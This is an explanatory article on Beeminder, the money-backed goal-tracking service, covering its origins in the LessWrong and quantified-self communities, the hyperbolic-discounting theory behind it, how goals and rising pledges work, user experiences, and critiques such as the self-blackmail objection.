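# Beeminder and commitment tools in the rationalist and quantified-self communities

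## The problem Beeminder addresses and where it came from

Beeminder is an online service that plots a user's progress toward a goal on a graph and charges the user when the data cross a line the user has set. Daniel Reeves and Bethany Soule founded it in 2010 and recruited many of its first users from LessWrong, a forum on human rationality, and from people who keep data on their own lives.

The founders built Beeminder to counter akrasia, an ancient Greek word for failing to do what you judge best and want to do. For example, someone resolves to exercise, is able to, and would be glad to have done it, but spends the evening watching television. The term covers overindulgence as well as procrastination. Reeves treats them as mirror images, since procrastinators put off something unpleasant that would benefit them later, while overindulgers rush into a pleasure despite its later drawbacks.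 The founders' remedy is a commitment device, which is any way of changing your own future options or incentives to keep yourself to a plan. A shopper uses one when they pay extra for small packets of candy because they know a bulk bag wouldn't last the week.

### Why preferences reverse

Reeves and Soule explain akrasia by hyperbolic discounting: people value rewards in such a way that immediate ones get excessive weight, and their preferences reverse as a reward comes near. The usual formula is

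V = A / (1 + kD)

where V is the present value of a reward of size A that arrives after a delay D, and k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 per day, and a person can have either a reward of 50 or a reward of 80 that arrives three days after the smaller one would.

| When the person compares them | Value of the 50 | Value of the 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A week before the smaller reward | 50/8 = 6.25 | 80/11 = 7.27 |
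| Four days before | 50/5 = 10 | 80/8 = 10 |
| On the day | 50 | 80/4 = 20 |

A week before the smaller reward is due, the person plans to wait three more days for the 80. Four days before, the two rewards seem equally attractive, and on the day itself the person strongly prefers the 50. Exponential discounting, the method banks use to compute interest, never produces this reversal. It multiplies a reward's value by the same factor for every day of delay, so a three-day gap reduces the larger reward's value by the same proportion whether the gap begins today or next month. An exponential discounter can be extremely impatient, but won't switch from the larger reward to the smaller one just because both are closer.

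The same arithmetic shows how large a penalty would keep the person to the plan. On the day, the smaller reward is worth 30 more to them than the larger one, so an immediate fine of more than 30 would make them wait. A fine due three days later would have to exceed 120, because the person divides it by four, like everything else that far off. A week ahead, they would readily agree to either fine, since they intend to wait and expect never to pay.

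These ideas are much older than the company. In 1955–56, the economist R. H. Strotz published the earliest economic treatment of time inconsistency that Reeves knows of. Thomas Schelling, a game theorist, showed how people can gain by limiting their own options, first against opponents and then against themselves. George Ainslie studied impulsiveness in pigeons and later argued for hyperbolic discounting in *Breakdown of Will*. He also wanted to explain puzzles about willpower. Scattered Thoughts' *notes on breakdown of will* (2017) lists some of them: people usually use willpower to keep a general rule, such as a diet, and hardly ever for a one-off trip to the gym, and each success makes the next struggle easier.

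### Reeves's case for binding

Reeves set out the argument for Beeminder in *How To Do What You Want* (2010), an essay on the blog Messy Matters, and later reworked it as the first post on the company's blog. As evidence that people are inconsistent, the essay cites a study of online grocery orders, in which people ordering for next-day delivery bought a lot more ice cream and a lot fewer vegetables than people ordering for the following week.

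Reeves takes the example of a kidnapping from Schelling. The victim promises not to go to the police, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe it, because the victim will have no reason to keep quiet once free. If the victim can first hand over something incriminating, the promise becomes credible and both sides gain. Reeves sees a person making a resolution as in the victim's position, with their future self as the other party. In Reeves's view, most advice about procrastination (make lists, break the task into chunks, buy a treadmill) fails because the self who has to carry out the plan is as smart as the one who made it and will see through the tricks, so only changing that later self's options or incentives will work.

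The reasons Reeves gives don't fully support the claim that only binding works. The claim seems plausible partly because Reeves defines binding broadly. The blog's straw poll of commitment devices includes deleting games from a computer (the most popular, with 1,609 votes), signing up for a class (1,461) and going somewhere without internet access (1,456), so much ordinary advice about removing temptation already counts as binding. But some remedies reported by LessWrong users involve no binding. One commenter there told Reeves that being in a better mood reduced procrastination, or at least the guilty kind.

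Reeves regarded most of the devices in the poll as band-aids, because people were not committing hard enough. Certificates of deposit with withdrawal penalties, about the nearest thing on the list to a cash fine, came last with 128 votes. Reeves argues that a procrastinator who promised a friend a painful sum for failing to lose twenty pounds in a year would ignore the contract for ten months and starve for the last two. A distant deadline creates a second commitment problem, which is getting started. Under the formula, with k at 1 per day, a $1,000 forfeit a year away counts as only $2.73 in today's decision, hardly more than the $2.50 for a $5 forfeit due tomorrow.

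So the distant goal has to become a daily one. A graph turns "twenty pounds by next year" into a weight that the user must not exceed tomorrow morning, with money at risk on each day's reading. Reeves says "Absolutely not" to people who think they should still win if they stray and then catch up. One slice of pie makes no difference to next year's weight, so people can excuse each slice they eat. Public shame is a poor substitute for money here because the embarrassment is slight at first and grows only as gradually as the user drifts off course.

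The essay appeared on 15 November 2010 with an offer from Reeves to pay a reader $1,000 if it was still the blog's top story on 1 December, and another $1,000 if Reeves's daily average of work on the blog fell below a set line before the end of the year. Reeves added the second wager because the first had the fault that the essay criticizes. Reeves kept the money, then staked $5,000 on a similar contract and kept that too. The wagers show the scheme working before it had paying customers, though one motivated founder is not much of a test.

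Reeves's view of the "future self" changed early on. In 2009 he told LessWrong readers to drop the charade that their present and future selves were the same person. By 2010 he was calling the talk of several selves a rhetorical device. He argued that a person has one true self, and that immediate consequences distort its judgment as a drug would. The difference matters because critics who call such tools self-blackmail start by asking what right the self who makes a plan has to coerce the self who must carry it out.

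### Doubts about the theory

Economists often presume that people wanted to do whatever they did. Reeves replies that people pay to restrict their own choices, which would make no sense if they endorsed the choices they would otherwise make. Econlib, an economics site, used the same test to argue the opposite when stickK, an earlier service for staking money on goals, was about to launch. It forecast a niche market because most alcoholics and obese people do not want to take out a contract on themselves. But low demand is weak evidence that people endorse their choices, since a customer has to foresee the lapse and know that such contracts exist. Beeminder guessed that 99% of the population had never heard of any of the companies selling them.

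The blogger taw, a Beeminder user, raised a more theoretical objection in *Akrasia Theory and Beeminder update* (2013). If hyperbolic discounting is a mistake, animals that made it slightly less should have outbred the rest. Exponential discounting is mathematically simple, so it is hard to argue that brains cannot do it. Perhaps it never happened to evolve, or perhaps other rules of thumb compensate for the error outside the laboratory. But taw leaned toward the view that hyperbolic discounting is the better model of the world, because real processes are mixtures, and a mixture of exponential decays looks hyperbolic.

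taw offered this as a hunch, but it has an exact form. Suppose both rewards run the same constant daily risk of vanishing, and the person does not know how large the risk is, only that small risks are likelier than large ones (an exponential distribution with mean k). The chance that a reward survives D days is then 1/(1 + kD), which is the hyperbolic curve. Someone who discounts for this reason, however, has no cause to reverse. A week in which nothing vanishes is evidence that the risk is low. With the numbers used above, the estimated risk drops from 1 to 1/8 per day, and the 80 in three days is now worth about 58 against the 50 at hand. The argument can justify the curve, but it leaves the broken resolution unexplained.

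Reeves replied in the comments that the habit had probably worked in the ancestral environment and misfires in the modern one, like the appetite for fat and sugar, and cited Ainslie's pigeon experiment. taw read the paper and was not persuaded, because birds giving up two thirds of their food to eat three seconds sooner looked like an artifact of the experiment. taw still used Beeminder, and the same post reports on six goals, with an average of 34 days left before any of them would cost money.

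Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger widely read on LessWrong, proposed a different mechanism in his 2021 Astral Codex Ten post *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower*. In his account, three processes compete to decide what a person does next. The first is a standing presumption in favor of not moving, the second favors whatever has brought the most reward in the past, and the third is conscious reasoning about what would be best. Each sends "evidence", in the form of dopamine, to the basal ganglia, the part of the brain that selects the action with the strongest evidence. Alexander bases his case largely on the effects of drugs. Stimulants raise dopamine in the frontal cortex and help people study, while very high doses of antipsychotics, which lower dopamine, can leave patients sitting motionless without eating. The theory also fits alcoholics who know for years that they should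 stop but manage it only after hitting bottom, when the evidence has become overwhelming.

Beeminder published Reeves's review that April. Reeves wrote that commitment devices are the answer under both theories, because they bring consequences near under hyperbolic discounting and add weight to the conscious case under the Bayesian theory. He admitted that this was "suspiciously convenient" coming from someone who sells commitment devices, but argued that every theory of akrasia he could conceive of comes down to giving immediate consequences too much weight, so the practical remedy is the same.

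That goes too far. Alexander's own post describes a school of thought, which he rejects, that sees weak willpower as a conflict between parts of the mind and prescribes therapy to reconcile them. A fine does not reconcile them. To the extent that the theories do converge, a user's success with Beeminder is not evidence for one over another.

In the forum thread *Bayesian Willpower*, a user pressed Reeves to explain how Alexander's model produces preference reversals. Reeves suggested that the reward-seeking process has no influence on decisions about next week but overpowers reason in decisions about today. The resulting discount curve is cruder than the formula's, with a huge discount on anything that is not immediate and ordinary discounting after that. Another user thought the fine acted on a different part of the brain from the one Reeves had named, giving the reward-seeking process its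 own incentive to exercise and leaving the conscious reasons unchanged. Reeves said he was growing less and less excited about the Bayesian theory, but he did not reject it.

### From Kibotzer to the public launch

The practice came before most of this theorizing. In 2005 Soule devised what she called a Voluntary Harassment Program to get Reeves to finish a doctoral thesis, according to Quantified Self's *Toolmaker Talk* (2011), an interview with the pair. In February 2008 a friend who wanted to lose weight began emailing Reeves her weight each day, and Reeves sent back graphs showing whether she was on track. Soule, who had been tracking her own weight in a spreadsheet, wanted to join. They automated the exchange, brought in friends and family, and called it Kibotzer, for "kibitzing robot".

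Reeves introduced it to LessWrong on 18 April 2009 in *How a pathological procrastinor can lose weight*. At that stage, users made a real bet against the founders, with odds. Someone confident enough to risk $1,000 might win $50. Users lost the bet on their third lapse, and anyone who stopped answering the robot's emails got their money back. Reeves later said the warm response helped persuade the two founders to quit their jobs, which they did in 2010. That year they also gave up the name, which too few people could pronounce. A friend suggested "Beeminder", a pun on "me-binder".

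They posted on LessWrong again in 2011 with *Anti-akrasia tool*, inviting readers to skip the waiting list. By then users could change their commitments, but only with a week's delay. Beeminder opened to the public on 13 October 2011. The announcement included special thanks to LessWrong, and Reeves has since said that the company would probably not have got off the ground without LessWrong.

The invitation described Beeminder as stickK for data nerds. StickK, which came out of Yale and launched in 2008, sells commitment contracts, which are commitment devices with a stated penalty, usually money, for failure. The customer picks a goal and a sum, which goes to a charity, friends or family if the customer fails. StickK's contracts were not linked to the customer's data. Soule complained that people had to specify in advance exactly what they were promising and how much to risk, whereas a Beeminder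 user could start by tracking and use the data to choose a reasonable commitment. A guest writer for Beeminder added that a weigh-in on a fixed reporting date encourages people to dehydrate themselves just beforehand, which daily readings discourage. These criticisms come from a competitor, and Beeminder concedes that its own product is probably the hardest of the competing tools to learn.

The other early audience was the quantified-self movement, whose members record their sleep, weight, mood or working hours and compare what they learn. Gary Wolf and Kevin Kelly, both formerly of *Wired* magazine, started the movement in 2007. In *What is The Quantified Self?* (2011), Wolf recalls that thirty people came to the first "Show&Tell" at Kelly's studio, many with projects of their own, and that the founders realized they were making a users group, like the clubs for early personal computer owners.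 According to Swan, the community had 70 meetup groups and 5,000 participants by October 2012.

Reeves and Soule belonged to the quantified-self movement before they had anything to sell, and had presented at its New York meetings. Its members were obvious candidates for Beeminder, since they already collected the numbers it needs and liked looking at graphs. But tracking had not necessarily changed their behavior. Soule described her own case at the movement's 2013 conference. Since 2007 a program had been interrupting her at random, every 45 minutes on average, to ask what she was doing. As a graduate student she plotted the answers against a target of 40 hours' work a week, and the graph showed that she worked very little at the start of the semester and frantically at the end. "I was exhibiting the same behaviors as before, only now I had proof," she said. A couple of years later, while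 building Beeminder, she and Reeves began to bet money on staying above the target line.

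## How a Beeminder goal works and why it was designed that way

A Beeminder goal is still built around the target line that Soule and Reeves began betting on. If a user commits to writing for an hour a day, Beeminder adds up the hours they log and plots the running total against the date. A bright red line starts at zero and climbs by one hour a day, and the user's total must be on or above it at the daily deadline, which is midnight by default.

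By the end of day 8 this user has logged 10 hours. The line won't reach 10 until day 10, so they can take two days off, but they have to log another hour by midnight on day 11. Those two days are their safety buffer, the number of days they can do nothing without derailing. The goal turns blue on day 9, orange on day 10 and red on day 11. On a weight-loss graph, the points are individual weigh-ins, and the user has to keep them below a line that slopes down.

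A running total suits work that comes in bursts, because three hours on a Saturday cover three days. It also keeps working after a lapse, unlike a streak. The blog Messy Matters had kept going for three years by never missing a month, but Beeminder pointed out in 2012 that a streak loses all its motivating power once it is broken. The drawback of a running total is that a user who gets far ahead can then idle for weeks. Some users prevent this with a ratchet, a setting that trims the surplus. One writer on Beeminder's blog uses it for reading goals, so that five pages are due every day, no matter how many they read the day before.

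The user also controls the slope of the line. Strotz had suggested in the 1950s that people avoid serious commitment devices because they can't be sure what they will want later or what opportunities will come up. The founders tried to solve this problem by giving each goal two targets, one ambitious and one a bare minimum, but found the result messy and sometimes paralyzing. In September 2011 they settled on a single target whose slope the user can change at any time, but not for the coming week. They encourage people to begin with a flat line, which commits them to nothing, and to make it steeper once they have some data.

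### The one-week delay

The delay before a user can make a goal easier is called the akrasia horizon. If the writer asks on day 8 to halve the rate, the change takes effect on day 15. Until then the line keeps climbing by an hour a day, so they must still log 5 more hours by the end of day 15, and half an hour a day after that. The same delay applies to taking a break, lowering the pledge or ending the goal. To skip day 11, the writer would have had to arrange it by day 4.

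The founders reason that akrasia distorts decisions about the near future, so a commitment needs to bind only for as long as the distortion lasts. They say struggling users rarely change the slope, because they want the evening off and expect to be back on track by next week.

There is little evidence for choosing a week. Beeminder's *What is the akrasia horizon?* cites the study of online grocery orders, "raw guesswork" backed by years of experience, and the convenience of a familiar unit. The grocery study suggests that people choose better a week ahead than a day ahead, but it can't show that a week is far enough, because under hyperbolic discounting the notice needed depends on the rewards. In the earlier example, with rewards of 50 and 80, the person's preference flipped four days ahead. If the later reward had been 60, it would have flipped fourteen days ahead, and a week's notice would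 not have stopped them from choosing the smaller reward.

A large safety buffer cancels the delay. Suppose the writer had logged 16 hours instead of 10 by day 8. If they asked that day for the line to go flat, it would level off at 15 hours on day 15, below their total, and they would never owe another hour. In April 2026 Beeminder called this "akrasia horizon immunity" and presented it as a perk, arguing that anyone disciplined enough to stay a week ahead doesn't need the service. That argument is less convincing for someone who built up the buffer in one enthusiastic weekend, since they can now quit on a whim.

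### From a road to a single line

Until 2020, users had to keep their data on a yellow brick road, a band with the target running down the middle. The founders' first graph was for weight, which fluctuates from day to day, so they gave the line some thickness. Beck (2012), an early user, explained that a goal of 10 pages a day had a road 20 pages wide. The Irish Times' *Beeminder puts an end to geeks wasting time* presented the width as an advantage because it let people fail a little without wrecking their plan.

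For the hour-a-day goal, the road would have run from an hour below the target to an hour above it. A user who always worked at the last possible moment would have stayed a day behind permanently. Beeminder gave the example of someone who set out to write 50,000 words in November and ended the month with 48,333 while still officially on the road.

Changing the slope caused a worse problem. Beeminder based the road's width on the daily rate so that the colored zones would be a day apart. If the writer halved the rate on day 15, the lower edge of the road would have jumped from 14 hours to 14.5. A writer on that edge would have had to work an extra half hour on the day the goal was supposed to get easier. On a flat stretch, such as a vacation, the road would have had no width at all. The founders wrote an exception for flat stretches, but it didn't cover nearly flat ones.

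For weight goals, Beeminder widened the road automatically and promised that anyone who stayed below the centerline today could not derail tomorrow. Beeminder later called this promise circular, because a person who can stay below the centerline can just as well stay below the edge. Users could also set the width themselves, so they could widen the road just as they were about to derail.

The founders finished replacing the road with a single line in June 2020. During the change, they shrank the roads on 1,200 graphs too early by mistake, and about 100 of those goals derailed at once, so roughly one in twelve had been relying on the extra width. Because weight still fluctuates from day to day, the user now has to guess their largest daily fluctuation when they create a weight goal, and starts with that much room.

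### Derailing and the pledge

If the total is below the line at the deadline, the user derails and owes the pledge. Beeminder promises in *Pricing* not to charge anyone over a technicality or in extenuating circumstances, and it asks after each derailment whether it was legitimate. It once had an elaborate emergency clause, but decided in 2013 that believing people was enough. Users who don't want the option to say a derailment wasn't legitimate can turn on No-Excuses Mode.

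The line then restarts from where the user is, and the pledge rises. In the early years, a goal froze after a derailment until the user chose to recommit, and some people put that off indefinitely. Since August 2013, goals have continued by default, and anyone who wants to stop has to archive the goal and wait a week.

Beeminder's *How much do I pledge on my goals?* lists the current pledge steps. The pledge on a goal normally starts at $5, though the user can keep it at $0 for the first week.

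| Pledge at risk | Total paid to reach it |
| --- | --- |
| $0 | $0 |
| $5 | $0 |
| $10 | $5 |
| $30 | $15 |
| $90 | $45 |
| $270 | $135 |
| $810 | $405 |
| $2,430 | $1,215 |
| $7,290 | $3,645 |

The schedule of rising pledges spares people from deciding at the outset how much money would motivate them. Reeves's mother once signed a $5,000 contract with Reeves's brother about her weight, and according to Beeminder, settling on such a sum and checking the terms for traps was stressful. She lost the money after more than two years, which worked out at $179 a month. With rising pledges, people reach a frightening sum only after smaller ones have failed, and by then they know how the goal works.

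Once the pledge reaches $10, it is always twice the total the user has already paid. Someone who is motivated only by a $90 pledge will therefore have paid $45 before reaching it. The ratio holds because the pledge triples after each derailment. If a user has paid P and has 2P at risk, derailing brings the total paid to 3P and the pledge to 6P.

The search takes time as well as money, because each derailment brings a week's respite. If the writer stops work after day 8 and only a $90 pledge would get them writing again, they derail on days 11, 19 and 27, and have no reason to write until about day 35. Philip Hellyer, a longtime user, calls this the "Month of Wasted Awesomeness". Beeminder shortened this period slightly in May 2024, when it stopped letting new goals stay at $0 until the first derailment. Nicky, a member of its support staff, also gave a financial reason for the change: some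 people kept their goals at $0 and never let a derailment stand, so they took up staff time and paid nothing.

When pledges rise in large steps, users pay less to reach a high threshold but can overshoot a lower one. A user complained in the forum thread *My brain rounds $30 down to zero* that losing $30 hardly registered, even with a nearly empty bank account, while $90 was unthinkable. About $40 would have been right. If pledges doubled from $5, this person would reach $40 after paying $35. But someone who needed $90 would have to go to $160 and would pay $155 to get there, compared with $45 to reach $90 by tripling.

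In another forum thread, *Explanation of the new pledge schedule?*, Reeves acknowledged a "no-man's land" between $30 and $90 and considered doubling as a compromise. In *Designing a more flexible pledge progression*, he proposed letting users choose a multiplier between 1.5 and 3, though pledges still triple. One reply, from a user called gbear605, questioned whether anyone has a single motivating sum. The user argued that the amount a person needs depends on how they slept and how much else they have to do, so a steep schedule soon raises the pledge above what they would honestly pay.

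Users can instead cap the pledge, setting a different cap for each goal and a default for new ones. Beeminder added caps because people often quit when their pledge rose one step past the amount that motivated them. Beeminder's *Can I limit how high my pledge gets?* warns that a low cap can cost more in the end. For example, a person who needs $90 at stake to do the work but caps the pledge at $10 will have paid $55 by their sixth derailment and still won't be doing it.

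Until April 2026, users could lower a pledge by only one step a week, so getting from $270 to $5 took four weeks. Reeves called this the wrong kind of paternalism and an accident of how the software was built. People could archive a goal and start a new one in less time anyway. Users can now drop to any lower step after a week, and they can lower the pledge and its cap together.

In spring 2013 the founders published a breakdown of their revenue. Almost half came from $5 and $10 pledges, another quarter from $30 pledges, and most of the rest from $90 pledges. Since a $30 payment is worth three to six of the smaller ones, there must have been roughly six to twelve derailments at $5 or $10 for each one at $30. Only one person had ever derailed with $810 at stake, and nobody with $2,430. These figures fit the founders' belief that larger pledges keep people on track, but they would look much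 the same if most users gave up before their pledges got that high.

### Who gets the money

Beeminder keeps the pledges, so it earns money when its users go off track. The makers of Euzoia, a rival app, complained on its Product Hunt page that with such services "Your money goes to the startup" and offered to send the money to charity instead.

In 2013 Beeminder defended its policy of keeping the money users forfeit, while admitting the conflict of interest. It objected to sending the money to charity because few people dread giving to a good cause, unless the sum is more than they can afford. StickK also offered "anti-charities", organizations the customer detests. Beeminder's founders agreed that this would motivate people, but objected that it does real harm when someone fails. Paying a company, they argued, merely moves the money to someone who can use it.

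Another worry is that the company will want its users to fail. The founders first answered this in 2012 by saying that the payments are a fair fee, which people who never go off track don't have to pay. But Beeminder saw that a penalty hurts less if the recipient seems to have earned it, so it tried to get users quickly to pledges large enough to hurt anyway. Reeves reported in 2016 that he had kept $810 at risk for a year and a half on his own goal of working on Beeminder, and that it "works like a charm".

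The founders later went further and argued that derailing is a good sign. Beeminder gave the example of someone who could always manage 2,000 steps a day. If they commit to 5,000, they will sometimes have to pay, but they will walk much more. In 2019 Beeminder claimed that the pledge that earns it the most money is also the best one for the user. It described this pledge as the largest amount the user will tolerate paying now and then, since a higher one would make them quit or choose an easier line.

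A formula that Beeminder published in 2025, half as a joke, suggests otherwise. It puts the daily chance of an avoidable derailment at

(r/R)^α · e^(−λs)

where r is the daily rate the user has committed to, R is the most they could do, s is the pledge, and α and λ set how strongly the rate and the pledge matter. For a fixed rate, the average payment is proportional to s · e^(−λs), which rises until s reaches 1/λ and then falls. Beyond that point a larger pledge makes the user work more reliably and pay less, and only the company loses. (This leaves out derailments that nobody could avoid, which cost more as the pledge grows.)

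The founders would reply that the rate doesn't stay fixed, because a frightened user lowers it. Reeves made this argument in the forum discussion *Derailing Is Not Failing; or, Beeminder Revenue Proportional To User Awesomeness*. But he conceded that some goals have an obvious minimum that a person either meets or doesn't, and that a huge pledge the person never pays works best for those goals.

Beeminder discourages users from starting with a pledge large enough to keep them on track, partly because, as Reeves wrote, the company "never gets paid that way." Ordinary users can raise their pledge only by derailing. Subscribers to Beemium, the most expensive plan, can choose a higher pledge without derailing first, but Beeminder is phasing that plan out. The 2019 post also raised the idea of unlocking features for people who had paid enough in derailments, but dropped it because a reward would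 make paying less unpleasant. Beeminder now increases the number of goals a user may have each time they pay for derailing.

Beeminder does not sabotage its users. The founders argue that a company that made its users fail would have lost them long ago. They also stop charging people who have given up and are letting derailments pile up, which they say usually happens because of depression. The conflict of interest affects smaller matters, such as which pledges people may choose.

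### How the data arrive

Users can type in their numbers or connect the goal to another service that reports them. Beeminder has dozens of these connections, which save effort and make it harder to cheat. It added YNAB, a budgeting program, in 2024, and the gaming platform Steam and the puzzle site Go Problems in 2026.

Hours of work are harder to collect automatically. In *TagTime*, Reeves and Soule (2011) explained why they had written their own tracker, which Soule had used since she was a student. People forget what they did, and they forget to clock out when their attention drifts. Software that tracks which windows are open can't tell whether an email is work. TagTime avoids these problems by asking users at random times what they are doing. Each answer to one of these "pings" counts as 45 minutes, the average gap between them.

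The gaps follow an exponential distribution, so knowing the time since the last ping doesn't help predict the next one. A user therefore can't gain by timing their work. If someone earned $100 for every ping that came while they were working, and pings came once an hour on average, they would average $100 per hour worked whatever schedule they chose.

Estimating hours from pings is noisy. Forty hours of work yields about 53 pings on average. The standard deviation of a count like this is its square root, about 7.3 pings, so the estimate has a standard error of about 5.5 hours. A commenter, mikero, proposed using the share of all pings that arrived while the user was working, which corrects for weeks with unusually many or few pings. For a 40-hour week, this reduces the error only to about 4.8 hours. Averaging over four weeks helps more, reducing it to about 2.7 hours a week even with the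 simple count.

TagTime's random sampling causes the most trouble for small goals. If the writer used TagTime, 13 pings by day 8 would register as 9.75 hours, but by Reeves's formula the 95% interval for the true figure runs from 5.2 to 15.7 hours. Someone who writes for exactly one hour has about a 26% chance of getting no ping at all. On day 11, with the goal in the red, the writer could do the promised hour and still derail, so a goal like this needs a larger safety buffer when tracked with TagTime.

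Answering the pings took Reeves about 15 minutes a day and Soule about 6. The program has never been easy to install, and Beeminder suggests conventional trackers such as Toggl and RescueTime to people who find it frustrating. *TagTime Web* is an open-source version that runs in a browser. Its developer answered random pings from 2020 to 2023 and concluded in *Tracking all my time, a retrospective* that the practice hadn't really brought the benefits he'd hoped for.

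## What users report, and the dispute over forcing oneself

Some people who recorded how they spent their time got little from it, but many who added a target line and a pledge of money say they get much more done. They disagree about how much the money helps.

Katja Grace, who wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, brought Beeminder many new users with an enthusiastic article in 2012. She committed to a number of pomodoros, which are 25-minute blocks of work that any interruption voids. Glancing at her email after twenty minutes meant losing the whole block, which was enough to deter her from looking. According to Beeminder's summary, she also liked seeing daily progress and being able to commit to a set amount of something without taking an extreme position such as vegetarianism.

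Brent Yorgey wrote *Beeminding for fun and profit* (2013) as a graduate student who had used Beeminder for a little over six months. He had goals for hours of research, pages of his thesis proposal, flash cards (100 a day) and learning Hebrew, and had paid only $5 in penalties. He was finishing the post because he would owe $5 if he didn't publish it within the hour. By *In praise of Beeminder* (2016), he had a PhD and a second academic job, had studied Hebrew for almost 150 hours, and had lost more than 15 pounds in six months. He wasn't sure he could have finished the dissertation without Beeminder.

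Yorgey's blogging allows a rough check. He wrote more than 40 posts while he had a blogging goal in late 2012 and early 2013, and over 80 after he began raising the goal again in March 2015. He blogged little in between, but he was writing his dissertation then and might have done so anyway.

In *Beeminder: A year later* (2013), a blogger who writes as jack reported going to the gym three times a week and slowly increasing the number of half-hours they spent really concentrating at work. jack found the graph, the reminder emails and an outside measure of having done enough for the day useful, but didn't want the fines and had pledged no money. Notices of failure discouraged them. The few times they failed or nearly failed, they had set the goal badly or something more important had come up, and they didn't wish they had tried harder.

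By contrast, the user who wrote *My stack* on the Effective Altruism Forum has paid thousands of dollars in penalties and still uses Beeminder. Their first goal, a number of short workouts per week, gave them the first exercise routine they had kept up as an adult.

The most detailed figures come from William Howard, a software engineer who tried Forfeit, a rival app whose users stake money on a single task and usually send a photo as proof that they did it. In *My experience using financial commitments to overcome akrasia* (2024), Howard described using the app for about ten months, with more than five tasks a day in the last four. He staked £5 on answering a message and £100 on publishing an announcement. He fails about 5% of the time, so a £50 stake costs him £2.50 on average. He sets each stake by asking whether he would pay that average cost to make the commitment.

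Howard staked £50 each week on having his highest-priority work ready for review by the second-to-last day, and managed it in seven weeks out of eight. He estimated that he would have managed it in two of the eight weeks before he used the app regularly. That gap is too large to attribute to luck, but Howard had just taken time off to plan, and he thought the change came mainly from no longer underestimating how long tasks would take. He estimated that his working time rose by less than 20%, so the penalty seems to have done more to make his commitments realistic than to make him work harder.

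The stakes worked for Howard, but one of his readers set up several Forfeit tasks and found them no more motivating than a to-do list, because losing $5 a day didn't feel like anything. Trying them did make the reader notice how careless they had become with money since starting a job at a large technology company.

### Inkhaven

Inkhaven, a writing residency held in Berkeley in November 2025, threatened residents with expulsion instead of a fine. Its 41 residents had to publish 500 words by midnight every day or be "asked to leave," as the organizer wrote in *5 Things I Learned After 10 Days of Inkhaven*. Beeminder (2025), a minor sponsor, noted on the fourth day that prediction markets implied that about 34 people would finish. All 41 did, publishing at least 1,230 posts in total.

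The residents were less sure about what they had written. In a survey that the organizer reported in *A Statistical Analysis of Inkhaven*, 36 of them rated the format of thirty posts in thirty days 6.4 out of 10 on average. One said it had helped them confront their procrastination but that they had published a lot of "garbage filler". Others complained that it punished long, careful posts. In *Inkhaven 30 Days 30 Memories* (2025), a resident credited "the whip of the posting requirement" with making the coaching and companionship effective, but had split long pieces to fill several days. They favored the organizer's idea of a "Weekhaven", with one post of 3,500 words a week. This would require the same number of words, so it would keep the pressure but remove the reason to split pieces.

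Reeves spent two weeks there as a mentor and followed the same rule, publishing fourteen posts. Beeminder admits that some were mildly embarrassing because he ran out of time to edit them.

The threat of expulsion was only part of the reason for the perfect completion rate. The residents had chosen to spend a month writing among forty other people doing the same, and when the survey asked for the best thing about the program, nearly as many named the people as the writing. At least one resident didn't keep up the habit afterward, admitting in *Hufflepuffs are a Hivemind* to a "No-Post December".

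### How goals go wrong

Most Beeminder users can escape a fine by typing in a false number. A user in the forum thread *Cheat Proof Beeminders?* admitted to manipulating data all the time unless a human judge was checking, and preferred stickK for that reason. To prevent this, the founders recommend automatic data sources. In 2013 Beeminder also suggested sharing the graph with friends, so that falsifying it would mean lying to them, and said that many users would rather pay than spoil a graph they were proud of. More recently, Beeminder considered banning any mention of fake data in its community, in the hope that nobody would think of faking data.

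The user who has paid thousands of dollars gives a more practical reason for never having cheated. If they cheated once, they could no longer trust themselves not to do it again, and the tool would lose much of its value. They pay the fines so that the tool keeps working for them.

Yorgey never lied either, but he noticed that with goals to do less of something, it was easy to neglect to report a number, even though inventing one felt like lying. So instead of limiting his morning email, he set a goal of turning off his computer before bed. Beeminder guards against such omissions by making users who enter nothing on a do-less goal eventually derail.

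Other users stay honest but do only the minimum, just before the deadline, which Beeminder users call edge-skating. Brennan, who had more than a dozen goals due every day, explained in *Brennan's Beeminder Journal* that a single day of safety buffer removed any reason to act today. The method had worked, with only a handful of derailments, but it left no room for a bad day. With twelve goals at $5 each, one lost day would cost $60, and at $30 each it would cost $360, unless Beeminder accepted the excuse. The founders reward a larger buffer with immunity from the akrasia horizon, but that won't help someone like Brennan, who stops working as soon as there is any buffer. Howard partly solved the problem on Forfeit by setting his deadlines at 1 p.m., so that he wasn't rushing at midnight.

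People who find that the method works also tend to take on too much. In *Day 20* (2016), a blogger describes falling slightly ill, having to invoke the exceptions they had written into some goals, and still derailing on others. Beeminder limits new users to three goals at first, which slows down enthusiastic beginners. But the limit rises with each paid derailment, so people can add another goal just after failing at one.

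Finally, a goal can measure the wrong thing. In *Beeminding Diabetes*, Beck (2013) described derailing on all three of her diabetes goals within three days. Two of them tracked the average and variability of her blood glucose, and one midnight snack ruined both. Reeves advises people to commit to what they control, such as doing push-ups regularly, rather than to a result that depends on how their body responds. Yorgey measured progress on his thesis proposal in pages rather than hours because he could have spent the hours adjusting the spacing between letters. He then padded the page count with old blog posts and grant proposals, which turned out to work better than starting from nothing.

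Padding is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people try to maximize it. Beeminder argues that this does little harm when people set their own targets, because they care about the underlying goal and can change a measure that isn't serving it. Inkhaven's residents couldn't change theirs, which may be why they kept splitting up their essays even though they disliked it. But Beeminder assumes that users can recognize a bad goal while under pressure to meet it, and its strongest critics doubt that they can.

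### The self-blackmail objection

The blog Sinceriously made the sharpest case against Beeminder, starting from a failed experiment. The blogger kept a file of commitments and believed that breaking any of them would destroy the file's power forever. The belief sustained itself, because if the file still worked after a failure, failing would have had no consequence and there would be no extra reason to obey the file. The blogger split into a commander, who made the decisions, and a commanded self, who did the work. This lasted about half a year, until the commander demanded too much in too little time.

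According to the post, Beeminder is a much better design than the file but relies on the same threat. Users who lie about their data and get away with it learn that Beeminder can't hold them to their goals, so it stops being useful to them. The contented user gave almost exactly this reason for never cheating. The main difference is that a Beeminder user can pay and start again. The critic and the user agree about how the threat works but disagree about how living under it affects a person.

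The objection is partly that people know less when they make a commitment than when they have to keep it. Jessica Taylor takes up this argument in *"Self-Blackmail" and Alternatives*, posted on LessWrong in February 2025, with the example of a New Year's resolution to exercise hard twice a week. In the fourth week the person is busy and tired. They had thought little about the year ahead when they made the resolution and didn't know how busy they would be. Taylor accepts that a threat could in theory correct hyperbolic discounting, but it also gives control to the earlier self, who has less information.

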